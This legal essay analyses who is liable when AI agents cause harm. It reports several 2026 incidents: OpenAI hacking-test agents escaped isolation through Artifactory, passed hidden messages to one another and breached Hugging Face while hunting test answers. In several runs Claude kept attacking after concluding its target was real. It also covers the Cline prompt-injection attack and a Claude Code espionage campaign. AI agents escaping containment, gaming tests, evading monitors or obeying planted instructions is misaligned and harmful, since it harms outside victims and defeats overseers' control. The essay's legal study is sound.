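| Warning to outsiders | Hugging Face found the break-in itself; OpenAI contacted it about its models on 20 July | 27 July, for break-ins going back as far as April | Public report on 4 August |

Lowering the safeguards was not careless in itself, because a laboratory needs to know how well a model can hack before deciding how to protect the public from it, and it learns little from a model that refuses every hacking task. The law has good reason to treat such a test as a permitted risk, but only while the model cannot leave the test environment or someone is watching who can stop it.

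### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI's agents worked on closed-off computers. They could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran its own copy of. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through it and were also using it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI's technical report says an internal team noticed some of this at about that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

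The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the gaps it knew about. It told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents got back onto the internet through a separate, previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied some private data.

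Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and a day later the staff connected them to the intrusion.

The agents had gone looking for answers to their test questions. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI says that agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried increasingly risky methods.

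### After the warnings

German law punishes breaking into computers only if it is deliberate. If carelessly causing a break-in were also a crime, a prosecutor would have to charge individuals, and what each of them knew would matter.

Until late May, the staff could reasonably rely on the network controls and on JFrog's product. People can no longer invoke the principle of trust once they have concrete signs of trouble, and the alarm of 27 June was such a sign. The people on call knew that agents built to hack were moving around outside their test computers. They could say that they did not expect harm to a stranger, because the activity they saw was still inside OpenAI's network. That argument is weak, since the purpose of the isolation was to keep such agents away from strangers.

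Whoever approved the restart on 7 July has a better defence. OpenAI had investigated, repaired the damage and closed the known route, and the agents then used a different one. But courts look at the type of accident, which had not changed. Agents with hacking tasks had kept testing the one program that led outside until they found a weakness. Other weaknesses could have remained after OpenAI closed the first route.

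Knowledge was also split between teams. The leaders who handled the July incident did not understand how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Each person could be acquitted because someone else had the missing information. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. If nobody had properly set such rules before July, the strongest case is against whoever was responsible for organising the tests. The division into departments did not excuse the directors in the leather spray case either.

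The prosecutor would still have to prove that proper care would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's reports provide unusually good evidence on this. The company already used monitors that read models' written reasoning, but not on these tests. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Wanting to measure a model's full ability doesn't justify leaving such a monitor off, because it only reads. The defence would reply that staff received an alarm on 27 June and let the run continue, so another alarm might have changed nothing.

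OpenAI also measured how often a model compromises the infrastructure around ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 runs would otherwise have ended in a break-out, and that the cut was exactly a hundredfold. The expected number of break-outs in 1,000 runs would fall to 0.2, leaving about an 18 per cent chance of at least one. A civil claim could still succeed, because the precaution would probably have worked, but a criminal court that follows the avoidability theory would have to acquit. The real figure is less certain, because the agents helped one another, so the runs were not independent.

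As with the hospital engineer, a prosecutor would do better to argue about what care required. If care required OpenAI to keep these tests switched off until it understood how the agents had got out, and OpenAI had done so, the break-in would certainly not have happened in July.

### Anthropic and its testing partner

Anthropic began to look for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. In all six, the task was to find hidden information in a fictional network, and Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The model did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

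In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems and led to the theft of a security company's credentials. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

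The principle of trust is a weak defence for both companies. Anthropic could say that it relied on a specialist to build a closed environment, and Irregular that it relied on Anthropic to state what it needed. In 1999 the German Federal Court of Justice decided a civil claim by a patient who was severely burned during an eye operation. The anaesthetist supplied concentrated oxygen while the surgeon used a hot instrument to stop the bleeding. Either method was acceptable without the other. The court held that the doctors could not simply trust each other, because the danger came from the combination and they had a duty to coordinate. A hacking model without safeguards and a test network with an open connection are dangerous together in the same way.

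Neither company had received a warning like OpenAI's before July, but both could have checked their records. Anthropic concedes that checking the connection before each test, or watching the logs as the tests ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The earliest break-ins were in April, and the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. A company can't warn people about a break-in it hasn't discovered, so the carelessness was in leaving its records unread for three months.

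The false instruction also affects who is to blame. If a human tester attacked a real company because his employer had told him the network was a simulation, he would lack the intent for a hacking offence, and the blame would go to whoever had carelessly misinformed him. If he carried on after realising that the company was real, he would be guilty from then on. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning and continued the attack.

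Who answers for that depends partly on whether the fault was mainly in the set-up or in the model. On 30 July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model, and on this account Irregular shares responsibility for the set-up. By 31 August Anthropic was more critical of its own models. It described a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which explained away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Only Anthropic trains Claude, so it can't pass responsibility for those two faults to a testing partner.

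Anthropic adds that its earlier published assessments had already described both faults, which makes it hard to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable. It also admits that reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating. To test the effect of such tasks, it deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its environment and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. The experiment shows that flawed training tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused the break-ins, which a claimant would need to prove. Anthropic says only that they may have contributed.

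Outside evidence would help a court here. In OpenAI's case, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Anthropic was discussing a review with METR in July and was still planning one at the end of August.

### When the tester opens the connection on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute could not claim a misunderstanding, because it chose to give the model internet access. That choice can be justified, for example to make a test realistic. But once the connection is open, only the model's instructions and the people or programs monitoring it protect outsiders. The standard of care for supervision is therefore higher than in a test that really is closed.

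Anthropic's position is better here than in the Irregular cases because the institute is an expert body, the division of work was clear, and a developer may normally trust such a tester to run tests properly. That trust would have been misplaced if Anthropic had withheld what it knew about the model's recklessness, or had seen signs that the institute was not watching closely. Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, and to run a monitor that ends the test when the model goes beyond them. It wants these limits phrased as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement about the environment may be false.

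An English victim would sue the government, which has been open to ordinary tort claims since the Crown Proceedings Act 1947. The outcome would depend on whether the supervision was careful enough.

### The software maker and the victim's weak password

JFrog is a factual cause of the Hugging Face break-in, since the agents got out through flaws in its program. But nobody can write complex software without flaws, and selling it is a permitted risk if the maker takes proper care. Nothing suggests that JFrog knew of either flaw before OpenAI's agents found it. After OpenAI reported the first flaw on 6 July, JFrog had to repair it and warn customers, but a quicker repair would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents used the second. JFrog would be in a much worse position if another customer had reported the second flaw in spring.

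The victims' security was imperfect too. Claude got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. The agents in OpenAI's tests used Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. In criminal law, these weaknesses don't help the testers. A company with a weak password has not freely accepted a break-in, just as a householder with a poor lock has not accepted a burglary. One reason to contain hacking models is to protect people with weak security. In a civil case, a weak password may reduce the compensation.

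The security company that ran Mythos 5's package came closer than the other victims to accepting the risk. Its scanner routinely installed new packages to check them for malware, so the company had chosen to handle dangerous code. But it did not expect to lose its credentials, and Anthropic believes that the scanner treated packages from that source as safe to install. A court would probably treat the company's conduct as carelessness rather than consent.

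Who should pay for better defences is also in dispute. OpenAI and other technology companies have publicly urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. In a suit described below, a campaign group argues that OpenAI is passing the cost of its own unsafe decisions on to everyone else. They can both be right, since organisations do need stronger defences against hacking agents, but a laboratory whose own agents did the hacking can't use that need as an excuse.

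### Why hacking law may reach nobody

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The security expert Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence requires that "you knowingly hack a website".

In the first famous case under the statute, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed thousands of them. He had not meant to do damage, but he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, and the court held that that was enough. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, meant their agents to attack targets inside the test. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), Hugging Face described about 17,000 actions with little or no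 human direction.

An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work, but only if some employee had the required state of mind. The closest thing to that state of mind in OpenAI's records is a line from an AI agent's written reasoning about Hugging Face: "This is arguably unauthorized". No employee wrote that line, and apparently nobody at OpenAI read it at the time. The subtitle of Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) describes the problem as harm without malicious intent.

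A prosecutor could argue wilful blindness, which American courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. It requires that a person believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The decision of 27 June to let the run continue is the best evidence of wilful blindness. The repairs and the report to JFrog are evidence against it, since people who are avoiding knowledge seldom open an investigation. German judges find intent where a person accepts a possible harm, but they would still treat someone who repairs a system and trusts the repair to work as merely negligent.

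Gabriel Weil's fear that nobody might be liable fits this case. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test score, he could have gone to prison, and OpenAI would probably have faced charges too. But agents did it, without a guilty mind, and no criminal offence matched the carelessness of the people involved.

Civil law only partly fills this gap. The federal statute lets victims sue, but they must also prove intentional access, and it excludes claims for negligently designed software. Hugging Face could bring an ordinary negligence claim, but California's highest court ruled in 2019, in a case about a large gas leak, that careless companies generally do not owe strangers compensation for purely financial loss. That rule may cover the cost of an investigation and new credentials, unless a court regards the altered servers as damaged property. Hugging Face has an advantage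 over most victims because OpenAI was its customer. If its terms of use forbid unauthorised access, it may have a contract claim, which does not require proof of intent. The companies that Claude broke into may have had no contract with anyone involved.

### Lawsuits and investigations

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its chief executive also asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* noted in July that neither demand was a lawsuit and that OpenAI had not agreed to either.

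The first suit came from a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September 2026. It claims that OpenAI broke the state's hacking statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST cites the decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the central allegation as OpenAI's failure to control hundreds of agents that it knew were running amok.

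LASST also relies on California's ban on the rogue-agent defence, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, but it still has to prove the knowledge that the hacking statute requires. If OpenAI argued that none of its staff knew, it would be denying that element, and a judge may well allow the argument despite the ban.

The other difficulty is that LASST is not the company that was hacked. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which is open to people who have lost money or property through an unlawful business practice. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident, and the state's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The law doesn't provide for damages, so LASST is asking for an injunction against further unauthorised access and unfair practices. Constantin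 (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that OpenAI calls the suit without merit. As of early December, news reports had not mentioned a ruling.

Such an injunction could matter more for future break-ins than for the last one. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents. If a laboratory now ran a similar test and failed to contain its agents, the failure would look much more like acceptance of the result, because the last break-in and these reports are on record.

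State officials have used consumer protection law, which does not require them to prove a hacking offence. A group of states demanded that OpenAI halt the tests until it could run them safely. According to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026), Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, then subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated state law. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology.

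Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported on 30 September, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating all three organizations. The agency subpoenaed the two developers in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives in what Curi (2026) calls an expanding inquiry (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

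The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone intended harm. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. German judges do similar weighing to decide whether a risk is permitted or disapproved. But the FTC would have to show an injury to consumers, and the direct victims of these tests were mostly companies. A deception case might be easier to bring if either developer had told the public that its testing was safer than it was.

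## Who answers when a wrongdoer misuses or manipulates the agent?

Sometimes a person intends the harm an agent causes, whereas nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute wanted a model to break into a stranger's systems. The user may direct the agent to harm someone, or an outsider may plant instructions in a web page or message that an innocent user's agent then follows. The wrongdoer is guilty either way, but is often abroad or unknown, so victims look to the companies that built and supplied the agent.

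### The 2025 Claude Code campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of break-ins. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. The hackers had lied to it about who they were and what the work was for.

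People still made the decisions that matter in law. They chose the targets, approved the move from finding weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided which data to take. They had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the next step. Someone who approves a break-in has chosen to commit it, even if an agent typed all the commands. A German court would treat the hackers as direct offenders who used a tool, and English and American courts could convict them just as easily.

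Anthropic was both developer and deployer, since it trained the model and built the agent around it. The hackers took over part of the deployer's role when they connected Claude Code to their own hacking tools.

### Does the hackers' free act protect Anthropic?

German law does not make it a crime to carelessly help a hacker. But if the campaign had shut down a hospital's systems and a patient had died, a prosecutor could have considered charging an Anthropic manager with negligent killing.

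The manager would reply that people may normally trust others not to commit crimes, and that the hackers acted freely and meant to do harm. The everyday-help rule also favours the manager. It depends on what a person knew, and although Claude had received the requests, nobody at Anthropic knew what these customers were planning.

The prosecutor would answer that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, and monitors accounts, because some customers are criminals. If a criminal's free act excused every failure of those safeguards, the duty to have them would be worthless. A court used the same reasoning to convict the father in Winnenden, whose son used his unlocked pistol. But the father had broken a written rule on storing guns, and no statute specifies how well a model must resist a customer who lies to it. The closest is the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful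 models to reduce serious dangers. The code of practice published under the Act lists hacking as one of them.

The prosecutor has the better argument on the principle. If care required Anthropic to guard against the hackers' choice, that choice does not end the manager's responsibility. The manager has a fairly good case, though, on whether Anthropic's safeguards fell short. Anthropic's monitoring caught the campaign, and over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and informed the authorities. But Anthropic had found people using Claude for hacking in June 2025, so this kind of misuse was foreseeable by September. The agent also worked faster than any human could, sometimes making several requests a second, and a better monitor might have detected this earlier.

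Even if Anthropic had been careless, the prosecutor would have to prove that better monitoring would almost certainly have stopped the hackers before they reached the hospital. That would be hard because the hackers had disguised their purpose. Under the German courts' approach, the manager would probably avoid conviction.

Anthropic justifies releasing such a capable model by arguing that defenders need the same abilities, and it used Claude to analyse the evidence from this campaign. The benefit to defenders is a good reason for the law to tolerate some misuse but, as with lane assistants, it does not excuse leaving out an affordable safeguard.

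### General-purpose tools

The companies have the strongest defence when they sell a tool with many lawful uses and know nothing about the particular customer. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, its owner sued the makers of the fertiliser in the bomb, arguing that they could have made it harder to misuse. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999 and treated the bombers' acts as a superseding cause, the American term for a later event that ends an earlier party's liability. Under the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, which many state courts still follow, a deliberate crime ends that liability unless the defendant should have realised that their conduct made such a crime likely.

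Mukherjee and Chang also expect developers to rely on a copyright case. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders that some customers used for unlawful copying, because the machines had substantial lawful uses.

Both comparisons fit a developer that publishes its model's weights, because like Sony it has no control over the product afterwards. They fit Anthropic less well, because it runs Claude on computers it controls, can see signs of misuse and can close an account within minutes. A company with that much control has less reason to say that what happens after the sale is someone else's responsibility.

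A prosecutor in an American criminal case must prove more than a claimant in a civil one. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that an accomplice must intend the crime to succeed, so knowing about it and not caring is generally not enough. It contrasts two prosecutions. FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings, but it treated them like its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case during the trial. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ads site, edited advertisements to hide that they were for prostitution and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. A jury convicted three Backpage executives. An AI company that weakened its safeguards to attract hackers would resemble Backpage, while one that merely failed to keep hackers out would resemble FedEx.

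### Safeguards known to be weak

Suppose a developer's own tests showed that a simple lie about the user's job defeated its safeguards in nine attempts out of ten, and it released the agent anyway. The developer could not then claim to be surprised when a hacker lied to the agent.

A New York case from 1983 shows how a civil court might reason. Two teenagers working at a school in Buffalo stole chemicals from an unsecured storeroom and left them in some bushes, where a younger child found them and was burned. The school authorities blamed the thieves, but the state's highest court held the authorities liable because locking up the chemicals should have prevented the theft. Section 34 of the newer Restatement would lead to the same result. The hacker's crime would not protect the developer in my example, though the victim would still have to show that stronger safeguards would probably have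 kept the hacker out.

Criminal liability would require worse conduct. A Just Security guide discusses two American cases in which defendants had ignored a danger. Ford faced charges of reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, but a jury acquitted the company. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which the dogs threatened people or other animals or got out of control. The guide suggests that a developer might risk prosecution if it received repeated, credible warnings of specific serious harm and refused to adopt feasible safeguards. Knowing only that criminals misuse AI would probably not be enough.

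### An account the company has already flagged

The companies' position is weakest when someone has warned them about a particular user. In 2012 a mother in Missouri phoned a gun shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a gun, and she killed her father with it the same day. In 2016 the state's highest court allowed the mother to sue for negligent entrustment, which makes people liable for handing something to someone they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk driver.

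Negligent entrustment depends on what the supplier knew or had reason to know about the particular recipient. When families of the children killed at Sandy Hook school sued the maker of the rifle, Connecticut's highest court rejected their negligent entrustment claim in 2019 because the maker had no reason to think that the wholesaler it supplied would misuse the gun. The court let a claim about the company's advertising continue.

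Courts may not extend the rule to online accounts, because it developed around physical things. But the reasons for it apply at least as strongly to them, since an AI company supplies its agent anew with each request and can stop, whereas a gun shop can't take back a gun once the buyer has left. If Anthropic's staff had identified the hackers' accounts and left them open for the fees, an American court could well hold the company liable for the later break-ins.

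German criminal law would go further and treat the staff themselves as accomplices, because the everyday-help rule would no longer protect them. If staff left an account open for a few hours to find out whom the hackers were attacking, a judge should hesitate to call that promoting the crime, but the excuse would weaken with each new victim.

A deployer that sells an agent built on another firm's model knows its customers, but the laboratory that developed the model may see only a stream of requests from the deployer. A complaint about one user therefore adds mainly to the deployer's blame until somebody passes it on to the laboratory.

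### Planted instructions

In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger plants a command in a web page, email or document that an agent is only supposed to read. The agent may follow the command because language models also receive their instructions as text, and they can't always tell those instructions from the other text they read.

Manipulation of an agent has already led to a real attack. Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent, used a second agent, running on Claude, to sort bug reports from the public. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could plant text in a report to take control of the sorting agent and, through it, put the keys for publishing Cline's software at risk. Khan says he told Cline privately on 1 January 2026, heard nothing useful, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline quickly switched off the sorting agent but failed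 to cancel one of the keys. On 17 February somebody used that key to publish an altered version of Cline's program, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers without asking. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it. The damage was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the attacker could have installed something much worse.

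When an attacker misuses or manipulates an agent, the attacker is the offender, and both the agent and the innocent person it works for are tools. If an attacker plants instructions that lead an agent to ask an employee to approve an invoice, and she pays it in good faith, the attacker has committed fraud by deceiving her. Where the attacker needs an innocent person to carry out the criminal act, he commits the offence through that person, as a doctor does when he has a nurse give a patient poison by telling her it is medicine.

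Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, extends the idea to strangers whom an agent hires. On the website RentAHuman, agents can already post jobs for people, such as attending a meeting or taking a photograph. A courier who delivers a parcel for an agent may not know that it contains stolen goods, and Krook expects the courier's liability to depend on what the courier knew. Krook proposes strict liability for the user where the danger is common knowledge. That seems harsh if a criminal has taken over the user's agent, unless the user ignored a clear warning.

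### Connecting the agent to strangers and to private data

According to the software developer Simon Willison, an agent is especially easy to exploit if it can read private data, is exposed to content from strangers, and can send information out. Deployers can treat this combination, which he calls the "lethal trifecta", as a warning sign.

Suppose the software company in the supplier case also lets the fitter's agent read incoming email. A stranger sends an email with planted instructions, and the agent emails the stranger the bank details of the fitter's customers. To apply objective imputation, suppose again that carelessly exposing data were a crime and that the accused is the product manager who combined these powers.

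The manager's decision is a factual cause of the loss. It also created a danger that hardly existed while the agent could only tidy order lists, and that danger is serious because the data can be stolen. The stranger acted freely and criminally, but German law makes an exception for crimes typical of a danger somebody has created, and this theft is a very good example. The fitter's employee, who asked the agent to summarise her inbox, would not have seen any danger.

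A con artist normally has to fool a person, who may become suspicious. The manager had replaced that person with software that was known to be vulnerable to deception by strangers, and had given it the customers' bank details. This weakens any defence by the manager that criminals have always sent deceptive emails and that nobody prosecutes the makers of email programs.

A better defence is that nobody knows how to remove the weakness. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully preventable. This defence helps the laboratory, which can only make its model harder to fool and tell deployers how far to trust it. It does not help the manager much, because reasonable care required only that the company either avoid giving one agent all three powers or have a person approve any message that sends customer data to a new address. If the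 company had separated the powers, this theft would certainly not have happened, so a conviction would be possible under both the avoidability theory and Roxin's. If care required only an approval step, the prosecutor would again face the problem of employees who approve messages without reading them.

Cline's position before 1 January was like the manager's. It was worse after Khan's report, because the company then had a concrete warning about this agent and could no longer rely on strangers not to interfere with it.

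Common-law civil courts would probably agree. The combination was careless because of the risk of theft, so an American court would not treat the thief's crime as a superseding cause. In England the claimants could rely on Lord Goff's exception for someone who has created a source of danger. Planted instructions fall between the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's categories of misuse and autonomous action, because a person with no right to give the order does so and the deployer's own agent accepts it. The taskforce's exception for misuse that a company should have prevented fits the case well. The fitter's customers might still fail to recover a purely financial loss.

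### The chatbot suits

American courts are already considering how far an AI company is liable for a user's deliberate violence. In these suits, ChatGPT was used as a chatbot. It gave answers but carried out none of the attacks. The users' own choice to attack is therefore a stronger defence for OpenAI than it would be for the maker of an agent that did the harm itself. The claims below are allegations that no court has upheld.

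| Suit | Main allegation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge victims, families and British Columbia | OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account and did not call the police | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims |
| Victims of the Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan | OpenAI has asked for dismissal; a widow is opposing its free-speech defence |
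| State of Florida | Negligence and unfair or deceptive business practices | Filed on 1 June 2026 and pending |
| Doe v. OpenAI | OpenAI ignored a woman's warnings about a user who was stalking her | Pending |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | A judge refused to dismiss it in April |

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits concern a company's responsibility after it has flagged a user's account. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school, and then herself. According to one of the lawsuits, described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's systems had flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another, which the company says it did not discover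 until after the shooting. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had discussed telling the police and decided against it. The claimants blame a senior executive, Chris Lehane, for that decision. According to Claims Journal (2026), his colleague Jason Kwon calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

OpenAI faces 37 claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. OpenAI first argued that the claims belong in British Columbia because the witnesses are there and the case concerns the province's police, gun laws and mental health services (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In early December the judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had fought to keep secret (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders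 release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

OpenAI mainly argues that it had no duty to warn anyone. In 1976 California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. OpenAI denies that it has any such special duty, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) explains. A chatbot company is not a therapist, and a therapist knows one patient far better than OpenAI knows one user among hundreds of millions. But OpenAI's employees had read this user's messages and thought them serious enough to discuss calling the police. The claimants can also argue negligent entrustment, which depends on what the supplier knew about the customer and requires no professional relationship. OpenAI would reply that it did take the product away, so the question becomes whether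 it should have noticed the second account.

German law imposes a narrower duty to warn. Anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder while there is still time to prevent it, and tells neither the authorities nor the intended victim, commits an offence. They are guilty of keeping silent, and courts do not normally hold them responsible for the killing. Disturbing conversations about guns would not trigger the duty without credible information about a definite plan.

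The claimants must also prove causation. Eight months passed between the flag and the shooting, and they must show that a call to the police in June would probably have prevented it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of the shooter's requests and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that she largely stopped using it after updates in the autumn. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had also advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. Backpage's staff intentionally did something similar for their advertisers. A chatbot's answer is evidence of poor safeguards but little evidence of what anyone at OpenAI intended.

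A student is accused of killing two people and wounding six at Florida State University in April 2025. The state alleges that ChatGPT answered his questions about weapons and mass shootings, some of them minutes before the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, defending a private suit, says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. If nobody at OpenAI saw the messages, the claimants must argue that its systems should have caught them, which makes this a case about weak safeguards. According to Law360, a victim's widow also argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

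The state's own suit has an easier route, because a judge could decide part of it without attributing any death to OpenAI. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It also claims that OpenAI's carelessness was "the proximate cause" of harm in Florida, and the gunman's free act matters to that claim.

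Doe v. OpenAI resembles the Missouri gun shop case most closely. The claimant says that she warned OpenAI about her former partner, and that an employee restored his account a day after an automated system flagged and closed it. If she proves that, OpenAI will find it hard to say it knew nothing about him, though a court must still decide what OpenAI owed her.

The Soelberg ruling does not help answer this question, because the judge did not need to decide whether OpenAI had caused the deaths. The judge rejected objections to the family's parallel suits in state and federal court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

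If a ruling makes liability depend on what a company knew, a company that reads fewer conversations might seem safer from lawsuits. Courts can prevent that by treating the failure to monitor as itself careless, as they do with a developer that never tests its model. But monitoring everyone's conversations reduces their privacy, and a judge would have to weigh that when deciding how much monitoring care requires.

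## How is the loss divided when several parties are at fault?

A criminal judge finds each defendant guilty or not guilty, and one person's guilt does not reduce another's. If the doctor in the hospital case was also grossly careless, the judge can convict both the doctor and the engineer of negligent killing, and each is fully responsible for the death.

A civil judge divides the loss among the parties at fault, which lawyers call apportionment. When one party's share goes up, another's goes down, so defendants have a strong reason to blame each other and the victim. In Germany, a victim can claim compensation within the criminal trial, and the same judge then applies one set of rules to guilt and another to compensation.

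### Who pays when $100,000 is lost

Suppose an agent wipes a photographer's archive, which costs $100,000 to recreate, and the law lets her claim for lost data. A jury finds the deployer 55 per cent at fault for letting the agent delete files without approval. It finds the user 35 per cent at fault for connecting the agent to her archive despite a warning, and the photographer 10 per cent at fault for letting her backups go out of date.

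Most American states use some form of comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's compensation by her own share of the fault. The photographer can therefore recover $90,000. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $90,000 from either defendant, and that defendant can then claim the other's share from it.

| Rule | Deployer finally pays | User finally pays | Photographer bears |
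|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, both can pay | $55,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several liability, both can pay | $55,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| Several liability, user bankrupt | $55,000 | $0 | $45,000 |
| Joint and several liability, user bankrupt | $90,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Any fault by the victim bars recovery | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

Several liability and joint and several liability give the same final result as long as everyone can pay, so the choice between them mostly determines who bears the risk that a defendant is bankrupt. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how harsh joint and several liability can be. If the victim of a $100,000 loss and one defendant are each 1 per cent at fault and another defendant is 98 per cent at fault, the victim can collect $99,000 from the defendant who is 1 per cent at fault. The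 argument for joint and several liability is that the deployer's carelessness was a factual cause of the photographer's whole loss, not just 55 per cent of it, and that she is much less to blame than the deployer.

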